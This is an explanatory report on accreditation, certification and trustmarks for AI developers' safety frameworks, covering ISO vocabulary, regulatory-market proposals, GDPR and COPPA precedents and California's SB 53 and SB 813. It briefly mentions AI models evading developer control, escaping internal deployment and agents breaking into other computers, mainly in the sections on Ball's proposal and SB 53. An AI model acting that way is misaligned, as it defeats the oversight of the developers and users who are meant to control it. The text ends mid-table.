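# Third-party accreditation of AI developers' safety frameworks and trustmarks

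## What do accreditation, certification and trustmarks mean?

Third-party accreditation of AI safety frameworks checks what AI developers promise about the dangers of their most capable models. A developer publishes a *safety framework*, a document stating which severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts and the safeguards it then applies. An outside *assessor* examines the developer, its framework or its models against stated requirements, and a higher body examines the assessor. The developer may then receive a certificate or a *trustmark*, a seal it can show to customers and regulators. Electrical goods have undergone such checks for decades, but they are new for AI. California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems when its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework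 For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such safety framework in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on these frameworks. A framework usually includes a list of risk domains, capability thresholds within each domain, safeguards for each threshold, and rules about who in the company makes decisions.

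In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, one risk domain is cybersecurity, where the worry is that a model could help people find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. For each domain, the company keeps a threat model (an account of how severe harm could come about) and sets measurable thresholds for two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. The company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with High capability, and while it is still developing one with Critical capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

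On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that it had mostly drafted in 2023. The rewrite may be sensible maintenance, but it also means that the standard was changing at about the time it began to matter.

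Anthropic's framework also changes. Anthropic (2026) lists a complete rewrite, version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, and three further versions by the end of May. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Some of the edits were small clarifications, but others were substantive, such as a revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who checks a developer against its framework therefore has to name the version they used.

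### Why outsiders cannot tell

Nearly everything a developer promises in a safety framework happens inside the company. An outsider can read that the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, but cannot see whether it ran the tests on time, made them hard enough or acted on the results. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days late. It also reported that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities, such as having it reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well be right. But nobody could have found them by reading the policy, and a rival that had the same lapses and didn't disclose them would have looked more careful.

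Careful testing takes time and staff. If customers, insurers and legislators cannot tell it from a well-written document, the careful firm gains little from the work, and a careless firm can easily copy the wording. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind one of the two California laws, expressed the public's side of this complaint in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, saying that nobody can expect industry to "grade its own homework".

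An outside check helps only if a careless firm would find it harder to pass than a careful one, and that depends on the checker. A buyer who cannot judge a developer usually cannot judge an auditor either, which is why accreditation exists. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's market for AI assurance (measuring and vouching for AI systems) and finds the quality of their services unclear. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could lead to harm.

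### The vocabulary

Standards bodies defined most of the terms with manufactured goods in mind. The reference text is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary known by its number, ISO/IEC 17000. ISO and IEC, the two organisations that run worldwide standardisation, published it and confirmed it as current in 2025. The term *conformity assessment* means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, meaning requirements that somebody has stated. The *scheme owner* states these requirements. It also develops and maintains the rules, which set out what assessors examine, against which requirements and by what method. A government, a trade association or even an assessor can own a scheme.

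The vocabulary classifies assessments by who performs them. A *first-party* assessment comes from the organisation under examination or from the maker of the product. A *second-party* assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product or organisation, such as a purchaser. A *third-party* assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who tests a model on a developer's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if the consultant belongs to a separate company. The standard lists a regulator enforcing a consumer-protection law as an example of a second party, because the regulator represents the users.

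An *audit* is a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils set requirements. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect. ISO/IEC 17000 also distinguishes *verification*, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. For a safety framework, an assessor could verify that the developer ran its cyber tests in March, but could at most validate the claim that the planned safeguards will be sufficient for next year's model, because that claim is about the future.

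After the audit, somebody reviews the evidence, decides whether the object fulfils the requirements, and issues a statement if it does. If the company issues this statement about itself, it is a *declaration*. If a third party issues it, it is *certification*, unless the object is itself an assessor, in which case it is *accreditation*. Much of the confusion about this subject comes from overlooking this exception. An accreditation body attests that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in doing specific kinds of assessment.

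Each statement has a scope and can lapse. *Surveillance* means repeating the assessment to keep the statement valid. The issuer can also suspend the statement temporarily or withdraw it. Even a valid statement gives no legal guarantee by itself.

Three other terms come from outside this vocabulary. *Registration* is entry on an official list, and its value as evidence depends on the entry requirements. A professional register may admit people only after testing their skills, whereas an auditor joins California's register by filing its details, services and procedures. *Licensing*, in the regulatory sense, is permission that the law requires for an activity. From 2029, it will be unlawful for an auditor to carry out the audits covered by California's register without being on it. A *trustmark* is a seal that an assessed organisation or product may display under terms set by the mark's owner.

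Legislators do not always keep to these meanings. Britain's Online Safety Act uses "accredited technology" to mean tools for detecting illegal content that Ofcom, the communications regulator, or someone it approves has found accurate enough. ISO would call those tools certified. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), an Ofcom-commissioned survey of 11 schemes, accordingly uses "accreditation" both for assessing products and for assessing assessors. A reader who sees the word in a law or a press release should ask what was examined.

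### The chain of trust

A scheme owner writes requirements, an assessor checks a developer against them, and an accreditation body checks the assessor. Governments commonly authorise a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, and these bodies also inspect one another against an international standard written for the purpose. A worldwide arrangement among them lets countries accept certificates that rest on each other's accreditations. A single organisation has run this arrangement since 1 January 2026, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) explains. It replaced two older organisations, one of which was IAF.

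Even when an accreditation body has approved an auditor and the auditor has certified a developer, the accreditation doesn't by itself establish anything about a model. The accreditation body assessed the auditor's staff, methods and independence, possibly before the model existed. To draw a conclusion about the model, one has to assume that this audit fell within the accredited scope, that the auditor did it as well as the audits the accreditation body observed, that the developer provided what the auditor needed, and that the requirements concerned the model and were demanding enough. Any of these assumptions can be false while the accreditation remains valid. For example, an excellent auditor can correctly certify that a company meets a weak standard.

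In September 2025, UKAS reported that it was close to accrediting a first group of seven firms to certify AI management systems, the procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work, against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. UKAS staff were watching these firms carry out assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS examines the certifier and the certifier examines the developer's management system, but neither step requires anyone to test a model.

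*AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, defends this indirect route, arguing that certified management systems are the only "trust anchor" available for complex models whose workings nobody can interpret. Both work for DAkkS, so they have a professional interest in this conclusion, and the claim is too strong as stated, because developers do test such models directly, as OpenAI did with Astra. Their underlying point is more persuasive. Accreditation requires methods that give comparable results when different assessors apply them, and there are no agreed methods of this kind yet for properties such as robustness.

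### From an extension cord to an AI developer

An extension cord in an American workshop is an example of the chain working. Federal workplace rules require approval of most electrical equipment, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) describes how a product gets it. American standards organisations, not OSHA, write the technical requirements. A private laboratory tests a sample of the cord against the relevant standard, then inspects the factory to see whether the production run will match the sample. If it will, the laboratory certifies the cord and authorises the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on every unit. Its inspectors then return periodically to check that the factory is still making the same cord.

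OSHA requires the laboratory to be independent of manufacturers and vendors, reviews its procedures and evaluates it regularly. OSHA calls its approval "recognition", but it functions as accreditation. The approval covers only named test standards and sites.

The person plugging in the cord sees only the mark, and OSHA lists several ways it can mislead. The mark may be counterfeit. It may be genuine but come from a test under another programme, or from a laboratory working outside its recognised scope. Someone may also have repaired the cord since it was approved, which voids the approval. A CE mark, used for products that meet European safety requirements, does not satisfy the American rule. The problem with repairs also applies to AI, since developers keep changing models and safeguards after an assessment ends.

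The sponsors of SB 813, one of the California laws, drew the electrical comparison themselves. EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* describes an earlier draft, modelled in part on electrical and mechanical standards, under which a state commission would have written voluntary AI safety standards. In this comparison, a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models) is in the cord manufacturer's position.

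| Place in the chain | Extension cord | Frontier AI developer, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law demanding the check | Federal workplace rules | Empty in California, where an audit is optional |
| Scheme owner | American standards organisations | Largely empty: each developer writes its own framework |
| Assessor | Recognised private laboratory | Partly filled: many firms, uncertain quality |
| Accreditation body | OSHA | Partly filled: work begun on management systems; Californian criteria still to come |
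| Continuing checks | Repeat factory inspections | No common routine for safety frameworks |

The most serious gap is the lack of an independent scheme owner. A cord manufacturer may not write the test for its own cord. An assessor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework can report full compliance even if the framework is lax, and two certificates issued on that basis would not be comparable. Kuch and Kirmes think the general procedures for certification already suffice for AI, but that it still lacks schemes for particular technologies and agreed measures, such as how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or what result would justify calling a model robust.

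CDEI, a British government advisory body, interviewed experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. In 2025, the UK government similarly judged the AI assurance market too young to get the full benefit of accrediting firms, and warned that certifying their methods could suggest a consensus that does not exist. It chose to begin with assurance professionals, through a code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually professional certification. That work is still in progress. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* names BCS, the chartered institute for IT, as its lead, with the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute central to the work on measurement.

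Certificates of competence in AI assurance were on sale in 2025, but the UK government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Assessors also told the government that they often could not get the information they needed, sometimes because clients feared for commercial secrets and sometimes because clients had never recorded it. A testing laboratory can buy an extension cord in a shop and take it apart, but an AI assessor depends on the developer for access to training data or internal test results.

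California plans to designate certain assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), as competent to judge AI risks. Mondaq reports that the state agency in charge has until 1 May 2027 to publish what applicants must show to be designated.

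## How is a layered scheme supposed to work?

California's IVOs come from a family of proposals that divide AI regulation into three layers. In baseline law, legislators decide which outcomes they want and what happens to developers who fall short. Government-accredited private bodies turn those outcomes into testable requirements. Each developer then writes its own rules under those requirements, usually in a safety framework, and follows them.

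Suppose legislators decide that no AI model should materially help an amateur make a biological weapon. That rule is too general to test a model against, so a private body has to decide which laboratory tasks count, how much the amateur already knows, how long the amateur gets with the model and what result is a fail. The developer has to decide which of its staff run the tests, how early they start and who can stop a release. The developer then shows its results to the private body, which reports to the government. The government renews or withdraws the body's accreditation and, less often, changes the law.

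In the extension-cord example, standards organisations wrote the requirements and laboratories applied them. Layered proposals for AI tend to give both jobs to one private body, which competes with other such bodies for developers' business.

### Three designs

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose the most demanding design. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. Their first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), came out nearly three years before ChatGPT, and a law journal published the current one in 2026. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write workable rules for AI, while industry lacks the public mandate to write them instead. Their scheme has five steps:

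1. The government sets outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to show that its methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company that the law covers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
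4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and can collect fines.
5. The government checks the results, for example by auditing random samples of a bank's transactions, and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

The private regulators should compete only on cost and efficiency, because none of them can keep a licence without achieving the required outcomes. No accident rate exists for biological weapons, so Hadfield and Clark would start from the principle that a licensed testing company must provide "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make a model help non-state actors produce certain toxins. An expert group in the licensing agency would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean, and add firmer requirements or metrics as it gained experience.

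China has already largely turned principles into metrics, though through a state-authorised standards body. Its 2023 rules on generative AI forbid services from endangering national security or promoting discrimination, among other things. According to Hadfield and Clark, the test that the standards body derived from these rules requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Nobody yet knows how these thresholds affect the quality and cost of the models.

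*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), borrows much from regulatory markets but makes joining voluntary. It proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private governance bodies. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that meet them and audit every developer once a year. In return, a certified developer would get immunity from tort claims (civil lawsuits over wrongful injury or damage) that arise when other people misuse its models. The immunity wouldn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or breaches of statutes such as civil rights law. It also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escapes from an internal deployment and injures someone.

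Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI to other infrastructure. The victims of a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, and intelligence has far more possible misuses than a phone line. He also thinks courts are a poor place to write the first AI safety standards. Few tort cases reach trial, courts award very different sums for similar harms, and only about half the money goes to victims. The telephone comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a phone company has little say over what its callers discuss, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for misuse. Ball lists both among the tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility.

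Fathom, a non-profit policy organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, promotes the general IVO model. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a government sets outcomes after hearing from the public, and licensed IVOs write technical criteria for meeting those outcomes. The IVOs then verify the models of companies that volunteer and award a "gold standard" seal to those that pass. A state can also add protection from tort claims.

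| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the outcomes? | Government | Mainly the private bodies, though lawmakers could add targets later | Government, with public feedback |
| What does a developer gain? | Nothing extra, since taking part is a legal duty | Immunity from tort claims over misuse by others | A seal, plus tort protection if the state offers it |
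| What happens to a lax private body? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence, and all its clients then lose their immunity | It loses its licence if it loses its independence from industry |

Ball's proposal leaves the least to public officials. His commission would judge whether an applicant has the technical ability to carry out the certifications it plans, and would have no broad power to make rules, so no elected or appointed official would have to decide how safe a certified model needs to be.

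### Why divide the work

A statute about AI can go out of date before anyone enforces it. Ball gives the example of laws that cover only models above some technical threshold. Lawmakers drafted many of these thresholds before reasoning models arrived, which owe much of their ability to training after the initial run. The thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A private body could revise the definition of a covered model without waiting for a legislature to amend the law.

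The argument from expertise is partly that governments struggle to pay enough to hire top engineers. Hadfield and Clark add that even well-paid civil servants would lack the incentives and support to invent new ways of testing AI. They cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University researchers that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. They argue that if every developer has to buy oversight, investors will fund better oversight tools. This argument applies only partly to Ball's and Fathom's schemes, which have customers only if developers find the reward worth having.

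Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to make it easier for companies to operate in several countries. They imagine seven regulators of facial recognition, some of which audit the training data, some of which run statistical tests on the results, and one of which uses jury-like panels. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, while Japan rejects the panels and the United Arab Emirates rejects the audits of training data. A company that hires a regulator that uses statistical tests can sell in all three countries without any government giving up its own goals.

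### The main objections

In regulatory markets, officials who answer to the public choose the goal, and the private regulator only finds a method of reaching it. This is Hadfield and Clark's reply to the objection that these schemes put public power into private hands. They raise the same objection to technical standards bodies. When the private Franklin Institute dealt with exploding steam boilers in 1836, everybody agreed that riverboat boilers should not explode. There is less agreement about what counts as unfair treatment by a hiring algorithm, and Hadfield and Clark think engineers should not settle that question for the public.

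That reply is convincing when the goal is precise, but whoever interprets a goal like "high confidence" also decides how much risk the public will bear. Hadfield and Clark at least give this job to a public agency. Layering is also easier to defend for biological weapons than for fairness, because the goal is about as uncontroversial as preventing boiler explosions.

Another objection is that developers will pick the most lenient regulator and the others will relax their standards to compete. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government will monitor results and revoke the licences of regulators that are too lax. This could work for car accidents, which are frequent enough to show which regulators do better. But when catastrophes are rare, a strict regulator and a lax one can both report no disasters for years, so the government has to judge their methods. That requires expertise, and the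 scheme was proposed because governments lack it. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will still have to hire technical experts. They also warn that the model cannot make up for a lack of political will, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the underfunded federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to examine how a government should pay private regulators. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing tools. Developers see this decision and then choose how careful to be. A regulator that invests has a net loss of 1 unit, while one that doesn't invest breaks even but never catches careless developers.

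A flat government fee gives regulators no added reason to invest, because lazy ones collect it too. A bounty for every unsafe developer caught can also fail. If developers behave well whenever they face a good regulator, that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and still loses the 1 unit it invested. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying a fee to every regulator except those that missed unsafe conduct they should have found. If the fee is *g*, the good regulator earns *g* − 1, while the lazy one, whose clients behave unsafely, earns nothing, so investing pays whenever *g* is greater than 1. The government has to discover the missed violations, though, so it still needs a strong capacity of its own to monitor developers.

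Ball proposes a collective penalty to deter leniency. If a private body ignores violations and one of its clients causes serious harm, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and every other client loses its immunity too. This gives developers a reason to avoid bodies known for leniency. But the penalty gets harder to use as the body gets bigger. A commission may well hesitate to remove legal protection from half the industry at once, and developers may count on that.

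Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. GovAI's count implies that about a dozen companies have frontier safety frameworks. If five private bodies divided these companies among themselves, each would have two or three clients on average, and losing one would greatly reduce its income.

### What a developer gets for joining

A voluntary scheme has to offer something. In law, the reward is often a *safe harbour*, which can be strong or weak:

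- **Immunity.** A court dismisses the claims that the safe harbour covers. Ball prefers this form, but suggests that it could stop at a limit, such as $500 million of property damage.
- **Presumption of compliance.** A court or regulator assumes that the certified developer met its duties. If the presumption is rebuttable, the other side can still prove that it didn't. Ball treats a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care as a fallback and expects that some developers would then stay out.
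- **Evidentiary weight.** A court or regulator can take the certificate into account, but doesn't have to accept it as proof of anything.

Other rewards come from the market. A government department or a bank could buy AI only from certified developers, and an insurer could charge those developers lower premiums. Neither reward requires a change in liability law or takes away anyone's right to sue.

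A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the strength of a safe harbour matters. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of a major lawsuit over misuse of its model. Defending the suit would cost $20 million, and the developer would have a 50% chance of losing, which would cost another $500 million. Its expected litigation cost is 0.02 × ($20 million + 0.5 × $500 million), or $5.4 million a year. Certification costs $2 million a year, including staff time.

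Suppose that under immunity, courts dismiss 90% of such suits at almost no cost and let the rest go ahead because they involve gross negligence or another exception. The developer saves 90% of $5.4 million, or $4.86 million, and is $2.86 million better off after paying for certification. Under evidentiary weight, every suit goes ahead, but suppose the certificate lowers the chance of losing from 50% to 40%. The developer then saves 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $1 million, which leaves it $1 million worse off than without certification. To break even, the certificate would have to lower the chance of losing to 30%.

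Immunity is by far the strongest incentive in this example, but it is an expensive way to attract developers. About $4.5 million of the yearly saving is compensation that victims would otherwise have received, so the public gains only if certification prevents more harm than that. Once certified, the developer also has less financial reason to exceed the standard. A careless developer with a 6% chance of a lawsuit would save three times as much, about $14.6 million, so if the audit is easy to pass, immunity appeals most to careless developers.

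### Europe's data protection codes

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already has all three layers. Under Article 40, trade associations and similar groups can write codes of conduct that apply the law to their sector, and public data protection authorities approve them. Under Article 41, an accredited body monitors the companies that sign up and can suspend or exclude them. Article 42 provides for voluntary certificates that last up to three years, and Article 43 sets out how certifiers are accredited. Each company still has to write and run its own procedures for handling data.

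A company benefits from a code or certificate because it can cite it as partial evidence that it complies, and authorities must consider it when they set a fine. Under Article 42, certification does not reduce a company's own responsibility. Authorities can also fine monitoring bodies and certifiers that neglect their duties. A fine is milder than revoking a licence, so it is easier to use.

The GDPR's record on speed is less encouraging. European authorities did not give their opinions on the first two codes covering several countries, both for cloud computing, until May 2021. They approved the first Europe-wide certification seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022, more than four years after the law took effect. Private rules gain public legitimacy through public approval, which takes time, so it is hard for layering to deliver both the legitimacy and the speed its advocates promise. If an AI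 scheme took four years to approve its first certificate, its requirements would have been written for models no longer in use.

### America's children's privacy programmes

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, offers a stronger reward. Websites and apps aimed at children under 13 must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces the detailed rule, but it also approves private programmes that certify companies.

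BBB National Programs, which has run such a programme since 2000, lists the conditions for approval in *Foghorn Whistle Blows*. A programme must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule does, independently assess every member once a year and discipline members that break its guidelines. In exchange, the law treats members as compliant, and in most circumstances they face the programme's own disciplinary procedures instead of a formal FTC investigation. Another programme, kidSAFE, advertises this "deemed compliance" to customers as protection from FTC fines.

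COPPA supports the argument about speed better than the GDPR does. The FTC must decide on a proposed programme within 180 days, including a period of public comment, but changing the rule itself took far longer. The law firm Alston & Bird's *FTC Publishes Amendments to COPPA Rule* (2025) dates the start of the last review to 2019, and the FTC published the amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) in April 2025. During those six years, a programme could have required more of its members than the old rule did, though it was not obliged to.

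The evidence on whether the programmes protected children is discouraging. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) automatically ran 5,855 of the most popular free children's Android apps and recorded how they handled personal data. They found that a majority were potentially breaking the law, mainly because of software components from other companies. They also found that the safe harbour programmes had no observable effect on compliance. PRIVO, which runs one of the programmes, rejects the charge of "rubber stamping" in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection*. It argues that members spend legal and engineering time fixing problems before they get a certificate. That may be true, but members' effort is weaker evidence than what the apps did with children's data.

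Certification also protected companies from a fairly small threat. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, counted only 31 FTC enforcement actions in COPPA's first 20 years, or about three every two years. The chance of a lawsuit in the calculation above was therefore tiny, so even the safe harbour's near-immunity was worth little to a company that expected nobody to check.

In August 2021, the FTC announced the first removal of an approved programme, run by the company Aristotle. Earlier that year, the agency had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. When Aristotle's answer was inadequate, FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval, and Aristotle withdrew on 1 June before the Commission could vote. Its members lost their favourable treatment, which is essentially Ball's collective penalty. But the FTC had approved Aristotle in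 2012, so a company that chose the programme for its leniency could have had that treatment for up to nine years. Samuel Levine, then the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was a "clear conflict of interest" when website operators fund the organisations meant to police them.

The 2025 amendments kept that funding arrangement but required programmes to give the FTC more information. BBB National Programs explains that each programme must now describe its business model every year, including any other services it provides, and submit copies of complaints about its members. Every three years it must report on the technology it uses to assess them. The FTC's *COPPA Final Rule* (2025) also requires a list of current members and the sites each programme has certified. The FTC can use that list to test certified sites itself and find out what a programme missed. A government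 would need this information before it could pay regulators in the way Bova and colleagues recommend.

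## What has California put into law?

California has enacted the lowest layer of a layered scheme and part of the middle one. The lowest layer is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that form part of the middle layer on 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for IVOs, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state. None of the three laws requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

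### The baseline

SB 53 covers companies that train a *frontier model*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duties appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for legislators on the bill as it stood that September.

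A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. In it, the developer must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses third parties to assess its risks. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The 30-day rule would be useful to an assessor because Anthropic and OpenAI often revise their frameworks.

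The law is about catastrophic risks, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also result from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

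When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It seems the developer can comply by stating that they were not involved at all. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, so developers may not have to report agents that break into another company's computers. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

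The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer. Private citizens cannot sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

SB 53 does not require any particular level of safety. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a lax framework can therefore comply by following it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer complies with its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That makes the framework a set of claims that an auditor could verify, if the developer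 had an auditor.

In *Trust but Verify*, a review of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this light approach as a way to gather evidence. Because AI changes so fast, they argue, strict rules could entrench the wrong policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking their claims. The review also lists decisions that will determine how much the law achieves, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation.

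Several of the writers have ties to the law they assess. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 expert report whose recommendations SB 53 follows, and he has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Their judgement that SB 53 is a "critical first step" is unsurprising, so their list of what remains to be done is more informative.

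### Why the audits disappeared

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required every large developer, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it complied with its own framework. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Legislators removed this requirement in 2025, in the Assembly committee's words, "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

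Earlier attempts to require audits had failed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader 2024 bill that included them, and legislators removed the audit clauses from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. *SB 813* (2026), a later briefing by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a letter from four business associations as a possible explanation. The associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards for audits and robust rules for auditors' professional conduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit, by what standards and with what accountability.

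That is probably only part of the explanation. The associations made this complaint in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to regulate auditors. A duty starting in 2030 would also have given the profession more than four years to develop. If developers don't have to buy audits until there are enough good auditors, few firms have a reason to become good at auditing.

According to the committee's 2026 briefing, Anthropic had wanted in 2024 to work out a testing regime gradually, but by mid-2026 it was calling for a law requiring advanced developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months.

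### Three versions of SB 813

SB 813 originally offered AI developers protection from liability in exchange for certification, much as Ball had proposed. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation applying to become an MRO would have written its own plan for judging developers, which the Attorney General could have accepted or rejected but not changed. Certification would have been a defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant had caused the harm through intentional misconduct.

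*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, uses a hypothetical case to show how far the immunity went. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee thought the immunity would even discourage companies from looking for dangers, because intent would be harder to prove if they knew less. It also expected MROs to lower their standards as they competed for clients, and doubted that the Attorney General could oversee them. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, believed that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to become MROs.

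The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, both opposed the bill. The Chamber objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and thought the Attorney General's office was the wrong place for technical judgements. The Consumer Attorneys had the better argument. They said a developer could already tell a court that it had met a good MRO standard, while immunity based on a poor one would leave injured people without a remedy.

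McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, and companies that only used the model would not benefit from it. The Attorney General would also set minimum requirements for the plans and write rules on conflicts of interest.

In January 2026, an amendment replaced this scheme with a state commission. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that the bill dropped the Attorney General's role, the MROs and the presumption. The change met the main demand of the bill's civil society opponents, who had urged McNerney to remove the liability shield. It also moved the technical decisions to a body created to make them. By June, the bill gave the commission seven seats and the job of writing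 two kinds of voluntary standard. Minimum compliance standards would have set out how auditors should check that a system met state law. Advanced safety standards would have described systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum, and IVOs would have specialised in applying them.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked this division because a standing commission could update its standards, while technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The Chamber replied that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts for such work. The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or, in effect, regulation, since the bill did not say whether the usual rules on public comment and judicial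 review applied. These objections are reasonable against a commission for all of AI, but weaker against one that dealt only with catastrophic risks from a dozen or so companies.

By the end of August, legislators had dropped the commission and both kinds of standard. The official summaries record the change but not the reason for it. The change removed the Chamber's main target, but also the only public body whose job would have been to write AI safety standards. The Senate accepted the final text 37 to 0.

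| | March 2025 | June 2026 | Signed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
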